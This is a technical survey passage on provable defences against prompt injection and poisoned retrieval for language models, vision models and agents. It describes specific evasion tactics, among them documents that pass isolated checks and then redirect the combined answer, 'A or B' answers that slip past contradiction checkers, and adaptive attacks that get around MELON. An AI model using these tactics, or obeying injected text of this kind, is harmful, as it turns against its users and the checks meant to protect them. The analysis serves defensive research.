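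Secure decoding with Mistral lost seven points of clean accuracy on RealtimeQA when it read passages one at a time. Reading them in groups of three eliminated that loss but lowered certified accuracy. Ten passages make only four groups of up to three, and one hostile passage leaves three groups untouched. If those three groups vote and none abstains, they must all agree for a certificate, since the lead must be greater than one vote and a 2–1 split leads by only one.

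### Where the guarantee applies

RobustRAG is for *single-hop* questions, which one passage can answer. To find out which river runs through a novelist's birthplace, a system may need one passage about the novelist and another about the town, and no isolated run includes both. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones but leave that to future work. Even for a single-hop question, the filter removes a correct answer that only one passage contains. This is a serious limitation for private documents and many web searches.

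The proof also needs *deterministic decoding*, meaning that the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. The defender checks each possible final prompt only once, so if the model chooses its words partly at random, a later run might produce an unchecked answer. GPT-3.5 did not offer deterministic decoding, so Xiang and colleagues averaged its results over five runs. The certified figures for GPT-3.5 are therefore weaker evidence than those for the other two models.

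RobustRAG's guarantee requires hostile passages to be a minority, but RobustRAG doesn't ensure this, because it runs after the search engine has chosen the passages. Someone who publishes many pages and gets several of them into the top ten can exceed the number of hostile passages the certificate covers. As with PatchCleanser, the defender also can't check whether a live query is certified, in this case because the check requires the honest passages and the reference answer.

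Finally, the certificate covers only the text of an answer. For factual questions, the score checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the response, so "Everest or K2" would count as correct. The certificate doesn't cover what the model does while it reads a passage, and an attacker may have full control of the model during each isolated run on a hostile passage. The filter limits the damage if the model can only return text, but a model that can also call tools might carry out the attacker's instruction before aggregation starts. Xiang and colleagues mention the threat of an injected command to send the user's search history to an attacker's website. RobustRAG can keep that command from deciding the answer, but only the surrounding software can ensure that the isolated runs have no way to send anything.

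## What do the newer guarantees for retrieval assume?

Several later defences try to remove the hostile documents and let the model use the rest more or less as usual. This recovers much of the accuracy that RobustRAG loses on long answers. But proving that a filter removes hostile documents requires assuming that they differ from honest ones in some way, an assumption RobustRAG's proof doesn't need. Because the attacker writes the hostile documents, they may be able to remove that difference.

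### Choosing the documents that agree

ReliabilityRAG, the successor by Shen and colleagues, begins with isolated runs, as RobustRAG does, and then selects whole documents:

1. Ask the model the question once for each document, and drop any document that produces "I don't know".
2. Compare every pair of answers with a *natural language inference* model, a classifier that judges whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither.
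3. Find the largest set of documents whose answers contain no contradictory pair. If several sets are equally large, take the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. Give the documents in that set to the model together and return its answer.

Suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 agree with each other, documents 1, 2 and 5 also agree, and no larger set is consistent. The defence picks 1, 2 and 3 because it breaks ties by rank. Shen and colleagues use this rule because search engine developers have spent decades making it hard for spammers to reach the top results.

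If the inference model never makes a mistake, the guarantee is exact. Let $k$ be the number of documents and $k'$ the number of hostile ones, with $k' < k/2$. The honest documents all agree, so they form a consistent set of size $k-k'$. Every hostile answer contradicts every honest one, so a consistent set that includes a hostile document contains only hostile documents and has at most $k'$ members. The honest set is larger, so the defence selects it. With ten documents, the guarantee holds with up to four hostile ones.

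Theorem 1 in the paper allows for mistakes. Let $m = k - k'$ be the number of honest documents. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the highest probability that the inference model sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\varepsilon_2$ the highest probability that it misses one between an honest answer and a hostile one. The theorem requires $k' \le k/5$ and

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m},$$

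where $e \approx 2.718$ and the constants satisfy $0 < \mu < \tfrac12$ and $0 < \delta < 1$. The probability that the selected set contains a hostile document then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, once $k$ is large enough.

For ten documents, two of them hostile, $\varepsilon_1$ must be below 6.25% whatever the value of $\mu$. Choosing $\mu = 1/4$ tightens that limit to 3.1% and allows $\varepsilon_2$ up to about 23%. Even then, the theorem gives no probability for ten documents, because one step of the proof requires at least about 15 documents at this value of $\mu$. Shen and colleagues therefore simulated small cases, with $\varepsilon_1$ at 5% and $\varepsilon_2$ at 20% or 40%. With ten documents, the chance of selecting a hostile one stayed near zero until about three were hostile.

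The limit on $\varepsilon_1$ also gets stricter as the list gets longer. With 40 honest documents, $\varepsilon_1$ must be below 1.25%. An inference model that wrongly predicts a contradiction 1% of the time stops meeting the condition at 50 honest documents, so the theorem can't show that lengthening the list keeps improving safety for any fixed model.

A defender can measure $\varepsilon_1$ on clean search results. The inference model in the paper labels about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures cover all three labels, so they aren't estimates of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. Still, an overall error of 9% isn't reassuring when the limit is 6.25%.

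The budget is also smaller than the number of retrieved documents suggests, because $k$ counts only relevant documents. On average, 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contain the right answer word for word. If the model replies "I don't know" to the others, ten results leave two or three honest documents. The theorem's guarantee covers a hostile document only when there are at least five documents in total.

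### Must a hostile answer contradict the honest ones?

The bound on $\varepsilon_2$ is an assumption about the attack, which Shen and colleagues defend by pointing to the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a search assistant to recommend his product has to make it give an answer that the honest documents wouldn't produce. His document should therefore lead to a different answer than the honest ones do, even if it works by prompt injection, and the inference model can detect the difference.

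This argument assumes that a hostile document has the same effect when the model reads it alone as when it reads it with others. An attacker could write a document that gives "Everest" as the highest mountain and adds that the answer is "Fuji" whenever other documents are present. Reading it alone, the model answers "Everest", which agrees with the honest answers, so the document passes. The final call then includes its full text, and a model that follows the instruction answers "Fuji". RobustRAG's keyword method avoids this because it passes on only filtered words.

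The proof also treats the inference model's errors as independent from one pair to the next. But if eight uncorrupted documents all produce the answer "Everest", the model makes nearly the same comparison eight times. If an attacker words an answer so that the model misses one contradiction, it will probably miss the other seven too.

Shen and colleagues tested an attack of this kind. Their adaptive attacker instructs the answering model to give both the right answer and the wrong one, because the inference model rarely classifies "A" and "A or B" as contradictory. They tested it on a version of the defence for longer lists, which draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, favouring higher-ranked ones. The defence gets an answer from each pair and applies the selection step to those answers. When the hostile document ranked first, it reached the final set in 72.4% of queries, compared with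 61.4% for an ordinary injection. Accuracy didn't fall, apparently because the answering model usually chose the plain "A" from the honest documents over "A or B".

The 61.4% is the more worrying figure. The paper has a separate theorem for this version and gives an example in which hostile documents carry 10% of the sampling weight. A pair is then clean 81% of the time, and the probability that at least half of the 20 pairs are clean is at least 97.9%. The example assumes that the selection step is perfect and concludes that the defence returns a robust answer at least that often. In the experiment, a single hostile document at the top of the list also started with almost exactly 10% of the weight, but its attack succeeded in most queries. Shen and colleagues note that the top document gains weight once the defence drops irrelevant ones.

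Another of their tests shows that the measured robustness is weak evidence that the premise holds. The test reversed each contradiction judgment at random, with a set probability. At 50%, the judgments carry no information. Even then, with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the defence answered 51% to 55% of questions correctly under prompt injection, while ordinary RAG got 49% with the hostile document first and 12% with it last. Much of the improvement when the hostile document is last must come from other parts of the design, such as preferring higher-ranked documents and passing on fewer of them.

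### Agreement as distance

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also measures agreement between small groups of documents, by comparing their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of texts. By default, the defence retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible subsets of three. It joins the three embeddings in each subset into one long vector and measures the angle between each pair of vectors. It then picks the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets. The model receives a weighted average of that subset's three embeddings in place of the documents' text.

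The budget is the largest number of hostile documents that still leaves a majority of subsets clean. With the default eight documents, one hostile document appears in 21 of the 56 subsets and leaves 35 clean, while two leave only 20, so the default setting covers one. With 12 documents, two hostile ones still leave a majority, 120 of 220 subsets, but three leave only 84.

Let $F(X)$ be the chosen centre for the documents $X$, and let $X'$ be a version in which the attacker has replaced documents within the budget. Let $R$ be a radius large enough that the ball around $F(X)$ contains most of the subsets of every such $X'$. The theorem is

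$$d(F(X), F(X')) \le 2R.$$

The proof compares that ball with the smallest ball around $F(X')$ that contains most of the same subsets. The second ball's radius is at most $R$. Two majorities of one collection share at least one member, and that member is within $R$ of both centres, so the centres are at most $2R$ apart. The software finds the centre only approximately, which raises the limit to three times an estimated radius. In the default setting, the defender gets that radius by growing the ball until it contains 50 of the 56 subsets. Even if the attacker controls 21 of those 50, the other 29 are clean and form a majority of the 56.

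This proof holds whatever the attacker writes, but it limits only how far a vector can move, and no theorem connects that movement to the model's answer. The limits are also loose. Under attack, the average limit ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (about 48 to 134 degrees), depending on the model, dataset and attack. Vectors at 90 degrees have nothing in common by this measure, so the larger limits allow the attacker to replace the meaning completely. Tan and colleagues treat a smaller limit as a sign of a safer system, but their results across models don't support this. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need more than one document, Vicuna-7B had a limit of 1.87 radians and no successful attacks, while Qwen3-8B had a limit of 0.95 radians and a 9% attack success rate.

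Tan and colleagues describe the method's robustness as "distribution-free" and say they don't assume strict separation between clean and hostile passages. That is correct for the limit on movement, but the defence is useful only if the chosen subset is clean. For that, they assume *geometric separability* in the appendix, which means that most clean subsets lie inside some ball and every subset with a hostile document lies outside it by a margin. They call this condition necessary and accept that no distance-based method can guarantee a clean choice without a margin. This is an assumption about the attack, since the attacker can write a passage whose embedding is close to those of honest passages. Tan and colleagues also say they designed the defence mainly for planted false text "rather than prompt injection".

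*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar separation in a different space. A separate model, called a surrogate encoder, processes the question alone and then the question with each document. The defence records how each document changes the encoder's internal state and subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds a centre for the remaining vectors, or *residuals*, using a method that prevents a minority of outliers from moving the centre far. It scores each document by its distance from the centre and from its nearest neighbours, and passes on the text of at most the closest half.

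Quan and colleagues' theorem is stronger than PRA-RAG's. If fewer than half of the documents are hostile and certain conditions on the residuals hold, the defence keeps exactly half of the documents, rounded up, and all of them are honest. The conditions require honest residuals to point in similar directions and hostile ones to point elsewhere. Quan and colleagues claim only that these conditions describe the cases in which the filter should work, not that every false document meets them.

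One condition appears to concern honest documents alone, but it also depends on the attacker. The average of the honest residuals must be longer than a threshold. Since the defence has subtracted the average over all documents, the residuals add up to zero. If every document is honest, their average is therefore exactly zero and the condition fails, so nobody can check it on clean data. If one document in ten is hostile and has residual $z_p$, the average of the nine honest residuals has length $\|z_p\|/9$. The theorem requires this to exceed $1.25\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two honest residuals. Hence

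$$\|z_p\| > 11.25\,\Delta.$$

The theorem holds only if the hostile residual is more than eleven times as long as the widest gap between honest ones. It does not cover an attacker who keeps his document closer than that to the honest documents.

Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder that rewording can't remove. They assume that the attacker can't query the encoder. Three adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the algorithm but without access to the encoder, raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to at most 11%. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is publicly available, so the defender can keep secret only which encoder it chose. Quan and colleagues leave defending against attackers who can query the encoder as an open problem.

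### Keeping hostile documents out of the search results

A defence can also act before the model reads anything. Many retrievers compare the embedding of the query with the embedding of each document and return the closest matches, so an attacker may add text to a document just to make it match the query. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two defences against such text.

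RAGPart divides each document into fragments, computes an embedding for each and averages the embeddings in every combination of a given size. It runs the search once for each combination and returns the documents that appear most often. If a document has five fragments, two of them hostile, and each combination contains three, then one of the ten combinations has no hostile fragment, six have one and three have both.

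If a single hostile fragment can get the document retrieved, the attacker controls nine of the ten searches. The proof assumes that a mix of fragments is harmless unless at least two are hostile, which leaves the attacker in control of only three. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that averaging dilutes a hostile fragment, and that an attacker could overcome this only with a fragment whose embedding is unusually large, which the defender could detect. This is plausible for the attacks they tested, but it is still an assumption about text that the attacker chooses.

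The proof also assumes that, without an attack, every mix retrieves the same documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting loses its usual guarantee when a search returns several documents, because a hostile document can be selected without ranking first in most searches. Returning only one document would restore the guarantee but make the system much less useful.

RAGMask hides a few tokens of a retrieved document at a time and measures how much the document's match with the query weakens. It deletes the tokens whose removal weakens the match sharply, then ranks the documents again. The method resembles the masking of images, but it has no accompanying theorem.

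Neither defence can stop a false document about the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is Berlin", which matches a question about the French capital without any added text. RAGPart's budget is the number of hostile fragments in a document, but someone who publishes a whole page can make every fragment hostile.

The table sets out the premises of the four methods that come with a theorem.

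| Method | Budget | What the theorem proves | Premises about honest documents | Attack-side assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG, perfect inference | Fewer than half of the documents | The model reads exactly the honest documents | Honest answers never contradict each other | Every hostile answer contradicts every honest one |
| ReliabilityRAG, Theorem 1 | At most a fifth of the documents | The chance of selecting a hostile document shrinks as the list grows | Few false contradictions, and fewer for longer lists | Missed contradictions are limited and independent |
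| PRA-RAG | One document in eight by default | A vector moves by at most a computed angle | None | None for the angle; separation for a clean choice |
| RAGSentinel | Fewer than half of the documents | The model reads only honest documents | Honest residuals are close together | Hostile residuals are far from honest ones |
| RAGPart | A few fragments per document | Hostile documents stay out of the results | Every mix retrieves the same documents | One hostile fragment in a mix has no effect |

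A defender can test the premises about honest documents on clean data. PRA-RAG's limit on movement is the only result here that assumes nothing beyond its budget, and also the only one that doesn't imply anything about which documents the model uses.

### Measured accuracy and attack success

All of these methods do well against the attacks in their own papers. The next table gives results for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions with one hostile document, with figures for the same system without the defence in brackets. The ReliabilityRAG test used a prompt injection in first or last place among ten documents. The PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel tests used planted false text, among eight and ten documents respectively.

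| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | 60% (56%) | 55% to 58% (14% to 40%) | not given |
| PRA-RAG | 60% (61%) | 62% (26%) | 1% (46%) |
| RAGSentinel | 69% (71%) | 63% (53%) | 4% (40%) |

Shen and colleagues measured attack success only for the 50-document version of ReliabilityRAG. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, attack success fell from about 22% when the hostile document ranked first to about 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG did better than ReliabilityRAG when the hostile document ranked first.

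The rows aren't directly comparable, because the papers use different questions, search systems and judges. All three papers include RobustRAG's keyword method as a baseline with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, but its clean accuracy is 46% in Shen and colleagues' tests, 67% in Tan and colleagues' and 64% in Quan and colleagues'.

ReliabilityRAG's clearest advantage is on long answers. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 80.1 out of 100 on biographies when there was no attack, almost the same as the undefended system and 19 points above RobustRAG. Under prompt injection, it still scored about 78 or 79.

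RAGSentinel's attack success rate was at most 11% across three models, three datasets and three attacks, one of which was prompt injection. But it sometimes greatly reduces accuracy on clean inputs. With Llama-3.1-8B on MS-MARCO, a set of real search questions, accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. PRA-RAG's low attack success can also come with fewer correct answers. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG had an attack success rate of 3% and answered 37% of the attacked questions correctly, while RobustRAG had an attack success rate of 24% and answered 56% correctly.

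For RAGPart and RAGMask, an attack counts as successful if the search returns any hostile document, whatever the model then answers. By that measure, both defences reduced the success rate of all four kinds of attack tested. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, and RAGMask kept more of the useful documents in the results.

PRA-RAG also worked well in tests that its guarantee doesn't cover. Tan and colleagues ran it on 20 documents, four of them hostile, in subsets of five. Only 28% of those subsets are clean, and the theorem requires a majority, yet the attack success rate was at most 2%. The planted texts in these tests were evidently easy to tell apart from honest ones, but the theorem doesn't imply that this would hold for planted texts written to resemble honest ones.

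## Do agent defences described as provable bound every attacker?

A model that only answers questions can be made to give a wrong answer, but an agent that reads the same hostile text can send money or delete files. Several defences for agents, and for models that read images and screens, come with bounds that their papers call certified or provable. Most of these bounds are probabilities, which is no weakness in itself. If the defender makes random choices that the attacker can't predict, a worst-case guarantee has the form

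$$\Pr[D(x') = y] \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x),$$

where only the defender's choices are random. The attacker may pick $x'$ with full knowledge of the method, and the bound still holds. A bound that holds only for one kind of attack, or on average over attacks from one source, can look very similar on paper.

### Random masks against an image patch

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) study injected instructions that are themselves adversarial patches. A vision-language model turns an image into embeddings and processes them along with the prompt's text, so an attacker can compute pixels that act as a prompt without containing legible words.

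The defence, SmoothVLM, relies on such patches being easy to disrupt. Sun and colleagues took 300 patched images that had fooled the model LLaVA-1.5 and blanked out random pixels inside each patch. With enough pixels blanked, the attack success rate fell from 100% to about 5%. They call a patch *$q$-unstable* if blanking at least a fraction $q$ of its pixels makes the attack fail with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is the visual counterpart of the $k$-instability that SmoothLLM assumes for jailbreak prompts.

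SmoothVLM makes $N$ copies of the image and blanks each pixel of each copy with probability $p$. It runs the model on every copy, decides by majority whether the attack has worked, and returns one of the responses on the majority side. The defender doesn't know where the patch is and so has to blank pixels everywhere, which may also damage the honest part of the picture. Sun and colleagues assume that this damage lowers the chance of resisting the attack by at most $\mu$. For a patch of $m$ by $n$ pixels, let $B$ be the number of patch pixels that one copy blanks. It follows a binomial distribution with $mn$ trials and probability $p$, so the copy resists with probability

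$$\alpha \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon-\mu)\,\Pr[B \ge qmn].$$

The number $T$ of copies that resist is also binomial, with $N$ trials and probability $\alpha$, and the majority resists with probability

$$\Pr[T \ge N/2].$$

A patch 32 pixels square has 1,024 pixels. With $q$ at 5% and $p$ at 10%, a copy almost certainly blanks the 52 pixels needed. If $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ are 5% each, $\alpha$ is at least 90%, and a vote over nine copies resists the attack at least 99.9% of the time. But if an attacker finds a patch that still works in 60% of the copies, the same vote resists it only 27% of the time, and adding copies lowers that rate further.

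The bound therefore covers every random choice of mask but only $q$-unstable patches. Without the assumption of $q$-instability, the vote guarantees nothing, because almost every copy still contains some of the attacker's pixels. A random mask blanks all 1,024 of them with probability $10^{-1024}$. PatchCleanser does not have to assume anything about the patch's contents, because one of its masks always hides the patch completely.

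Sun and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make patches that still work after masking. Their adaptive attacker knew the exact masking method and optimised the patch against random masks, but its success rate remained extremely low after 8,000 steps, or about 50 minutes on one graphics card. They think such patches are hard to find because the attacker has to control hundreds of embeddings or a long sequence of words, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one label. The result is evidence that one search method fails at that level of effort, but it doesn't establish that no such patch exists. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed.

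Against the original attacks, ten copies kept the success rate below 5% on LLaVA-1.5, and the defended responses matched the responses to the unpatched pictures in 67% to 95% of cases across the settings and models tested. In the experiment, a language model judged whether an attack had worked by comparing each response with the text that the attacker wanted. A deployed system does not have that text, so it would need another way to count the votes.

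### Patches on an agent's screen

Agents that operate a computer usually work from screenshots, so an advertisement or an uploaded photograph can carry a patch. *AgentHijack* (September 2026), a study of such attacks, lists the existing defences as injection detectors, online monitoring and red-teaming, none of which offers a certificate. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) tested adding random noise to uploaded images. On one website, the noise cut the attack's success rate to 11.8% for one agent and 1.1% for another, but it gives no guarantee. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) calls its defence "theoretically grounded". The defence finds and masks the image tokens that most influence the output, but the paper leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

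The March 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* explains why certificates are scarce for these models. Existing methods suit single components, such as the image encoder. It is still difficult to certify the whole process, in which a model combines image and text, writes its output token by token and follows instructions.

Separate certificates for the image and the text don't cover an attacker who changes both, because each assumes that the other input is unchanged. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, prove a joint bound for a safety filter. They tested it on 400 hateful memes in which the picture and the caption are each harmless alone. The guarantee covers every attack within small limits, which are about three tokens of added text and an image change of 3.76, measured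 as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning five pixels from black to white exceeds the image limit, so the certificate does not cover a patch of any useful size.

The closest thing to a certificate for an agent's actions comes from robotics. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts double masking to models that take camera images and an instruction and output a short series of robot movements. The attacker may set every pixel in one region of each camera view, up to a stated size, and may move that region between observations.

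Exact agreement between masked copies, which PatchCleanser requires, is too strict for movements, since two slightly different paths may both pick up the cup. Let $A_i$ be the movement that the model chooses under mask $i$, and $A_{i,j}$ the one it chooses when mask $j$ is added. CertVLA executes $A_i$ as certified only if

$$d(A_{i,j}, A_i) \le \tau\, Q_{i,j} \quad \text{for every second mask } j,$$

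where $d$ is a distance between movements. The defender measures in advance how much each pair of masks normally disturbs the movement on clean runs. That gives $Q_{i,j}$, and further clean runs set the overall tolerance $\tau$. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $Q_{i,j}$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

The proof uses the same step as PatchCleanser's. One of the second masks covers the patch, so the movement the model chooses under that pair of masks is exactly what it would have chosen without an attack. The executed movement is within the tolerance of that movement. The guarantee holds for every patch within the size limit, however the model reacts to it.

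A robot that stays close to its clean movements can still fail its task, because an attacker could push every movement to the edge of the tolerance in the same direction. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that every run made up of such nearly clean movements succeeds. A defender would find this assumption hard to check, because it covers every path the attacker could cause within the tolerance.

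In simulated tasks with patches, the best model completed 94% of runs, all of them certified. Another completed 83.5%, and 61.75% of all runs were both successful and certified. On a real robot, a patch reduced success from nine runs in ten to four, and the defence raised it to six, three of them certified. These results come from tests against particular attacks. A different patch might make more checks fail and leave fewer runs certified, so 94% is not a guaranteed minimum, unlike PatchCleanser's certified accuracy.

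No published defence seems to do the same for an agent that reads a screen. A tolerance is less useful there, since a click 20 pixels to the left may press a different button, and two shell commands that differ by one character can have different effects. A defender could require exact agreement on the button or command, but this works only if no mask hides text that the agent needs.

### Hiding the user's request

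The masking defences above hide parts of the material that may be hostile. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide the user's request instead and leave the hostile material in place. If an agent proposes to transfer money even when nobody has asked it to do anything with money, the idea probably came from something it read. MELON checks for this before each set of tool calls:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual, from the user's request and all the tool outputs so far.
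2. The defence joins those outputs into one text and gives it to the same model with a neutral request, which is to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it.
3. It stores any tool calls that the model proposes in this masked run.
4. It compares each call from step 1 with every stored call, including those from earlier steps. If the embeddings of any two calls are similar enough, it raises an alarm and stops the agent.

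MELON keeps the masked run's calls from earlier steps because the two runs may reach the injected task at different times. The real run often completes the user's request first, whereas the masked run has nothing else to do. MELON intervenes only when the real run is about to make a call that the masked run has also proposed. Raising an alarm whenever the masked run proposes any call would be simpler, but it would also stop the agent for injections that it was going to ignore. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, so rewording the message doesn't hide a match.

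Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates four settings (a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an office) and has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each pairing a user task with an injected one. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out every step of the injected task. The table gives results for GPT-4o, averaged over four standard ways of wording the injection.

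| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.2% |
| Choosing the permitted tools in advance | 66.0% | 65.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o as injection detector | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.24% |
| MELON and repeating the request | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.32% |

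The last row is the strongest result because the defence almost eliminates these attacks and lowers performance in normal use by about four percentage points. But these figures are averages, and results vary widely between attacks. MELON cut the success rate of the most effective attack wording from 51% to 0.95%, but the share of user tasks completed under that attack fell from 54% to 33%. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

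MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 clean tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in outside material, such as paying a bill to the account named in its file. Zhu and colleagues argue that the alarms are justified because these requests are real security risks. The alarms are reasonable as warnings, but paying a bill from a file is also ordinary office work. The masked run shows only that the instruction came from the file, so it can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one.

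Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 48 of them (73%), the injected task needed no tool call, because the attacker wanted the agent to tell the user something, such as a recommendation to buy an expensive product. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect this. In another ten, the agent reused information it already had during the real run but fetched it again during the masked run, so the calls didn't match. In four, the agent invented information instead of calling a tool, and in the last four it called a tool that didn't exist.

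### The bound for many masked runs

The word "provable" in MELON's title refers to an extended version, which makes $n$ masked runs with different neutral requests, such as checking grammar or judging sentiment. Each masked run gives a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the alarm goes off if the average exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Let $\mu_V$ be the expected score under attack. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to fall from its expected value, gives

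$$\Pr[\text{missed attack}] \le e^{-2n(\mu_V - \theta)^2} \quad \text{if } \mu_V > \theta.$$

A similar formula limits false alarms if the expected score on clean inputs is below the threshold. Zhu and colleagues give an example with 100 masked runs, a threshold of 0.5 and expected scores of 0.7 under attack and 0.3 without one. Each expected score is 0.2 from the threshold, so the exponent is $-2 \times 100 \times 0.2^2 = -8$, and each error has a probability of at most $e^{-8}$, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The paper gives 1.8 in 10,000, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.

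The formula requires independent scores, but all the masked runs use the same model on the same hostile text. If each score is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, but all 100 scores are always equal, the expected score is still 0.7 and the defence misses 30% of attacks however many runs it makes. Zhu and colleagues tried four alternative requests one at a time and found attack success rates between 0.95% and 1.43%, close to the rate for the original request. Independence depends on whether the requests fail on the same attacks, which similar rates don't show. When an attack works through the agent's reply to the user, all the requests fail because there is no tool call to compare.

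A defender could get closer to independence by drawing the neutral requests at random from a large pool. The condition $\mu_V > \theta$ is harder to ensure, because $\mu_V$ depends on text that the attacker writes. If an injection produces the harmful call mainly when the real request is present, its expected score may be only 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of an alarm with 100 independent runs is then at most 3.4 in 10,000, so the larger ensemble makes a miss almost certain.

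The bound therefore ranges over the defender's choice of neutral requests and applies only to an attack that already satisfies the condition. That condition is an assumption about the attack, like $q$-instability, and in this case there is direct evidence against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attacks on Llama-3.3-70B got past MELON in 76% of cases, and in 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked, compared with an average of 1.3% in the original tests on that model.

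Those adaptive tests and all the results in the table are for the standard version of MELON. Nobody seems to have tested the ensemble. With 100 masked runs, it would need 101 model calls at every step.

### Sampling from a simulated attacker

Hostile text can also reach an agent through tool descriptions. In an open registry, anyone can publish a tool, and agents choose tools by their names and descriptions. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, estimate how often an agent chooses well when somebody has added misleading entries. Their method, first called CATS, is now called LLMCert-T.

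In the main setup, the registry has 300 tools. A search step picks the ten that best match the user's request, and a language model selects one of them. The simulated attacker is another language model, which writes five new tool entries, observes which tool the agent selects, and writes five replacements. This continues for ten rounds, and the trial counts as a success only if the agent selects a suitable tool in every round. A standard formula converts the number of successes in 1,000 independent trials into a 95% confidence bound on the true success rate.

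Let $p(a)$ be the agent's success rate against attacker $a$, and let $s$ be the simulated attacker. A worst-case guarantee is a lower bound on $p(a)$ that holds for every attacker whom the threat model allows. The trials measure only $p(s)$. A lower bound on $p(s)$ doesn't carry over to the worst case, because a better attacker may exist. An upper bound does carry over, provided that the simulated attacker is one of those allowed:

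$$\min_a\, p(a) \;\le\; p(s) \;\le\; p_u.$$

The two versions of the paper differ on this point. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, the ICLR 2026 abstract, describes a lower bound on accuracy that quantifies the agent's "worst-case performance", and reports that this bound falls close to zero under some attacks. This is less informative than it sounds, because zero is a valid lower bound for any system. The current version reports the upper bound $p_u$ and presents the certificate as applying to a declared distribution of tools. Yeon and colleagues also note that a stronger generator of tool entries might produce a lower figure.

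Read this way, the results are good evidence of weakness. With Llama-3.1-8B as the selector, the upper bound was 81% without added tools. When the added tools merely looked authoritative, with labels such as "[official]" or "v2", it fell to 50% after one round and 20% after ten. A bound of 20% means that the agent succeeded in about 180 of the 1,000 trials. Part of the fall comes from the strict criterion, since one bad choice in ten rounds fails the whole trial, so the 50% after one round is the fairer comparison with the original 81%.

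The search step was only partly responsible. When the experimenters ensured that a suitable tool was always among the ten candidates, the upper bound after ten rounds rose only to 43%. Of five added defences, the best raised the bound from 20% to 30%. The selectors tested had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may choose better. A language model also helped to judge which choices were suitable, and it agreed with human reviewers in 93% of a sample of 200. The stated 95% confidence doesn't account for its errors, and correcting them would move the two lowest bounds by up to five percentage points.

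In one test, the agent worked for an ordinary user and failed a trial if it selected an added tool that requested administrator rights. The upper bound on success was 65%. Sampling more tool descriptions could make that estimate more precise but could never prove that the agent is safe from every publisher. Software could refuse administrator rights to an ordinary user's agent whatever the descriptions contain.

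## What if the attacked document is the only source of the answer?

The proofs for voting, masking and isolated reading assume that the right answer survives in some part of the input that the attacker can't change. An agent that pays a supplier may find the account number in only one email. If an attacker controls the line containing that number, no defence that reads only the email can guarantee the right payment, however capable the model is.

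### Two inputs that an attacker can make identical

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be clean inputs with different right answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and suppose that the attacker can turn both into the same corrupted input $x'$, so that $x'$ belongs to both $A(x_1)$ and $A(x_2)$. A certificate for $x_1$ requires the defended system $D$ to satisfy $D(x') = y_1$, while one for $x_2$ requires $D(x') = y_2$. Since $D$ gives only one answer to $x'$, at most one of the two inputs can have a certificate.

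Suppose two emailed invoices are identical except that one asks for payment to account 20417733 and the other to account 58826190. Overwriting eight digits turns the first into an exact copy of the second. A certificate for the first would therefore force the system to pay 20417733 even when the second invoice is genuine. Detection doesn't help, because a system that always raises an alarm for this change must also raise one for the genuine second invoice.

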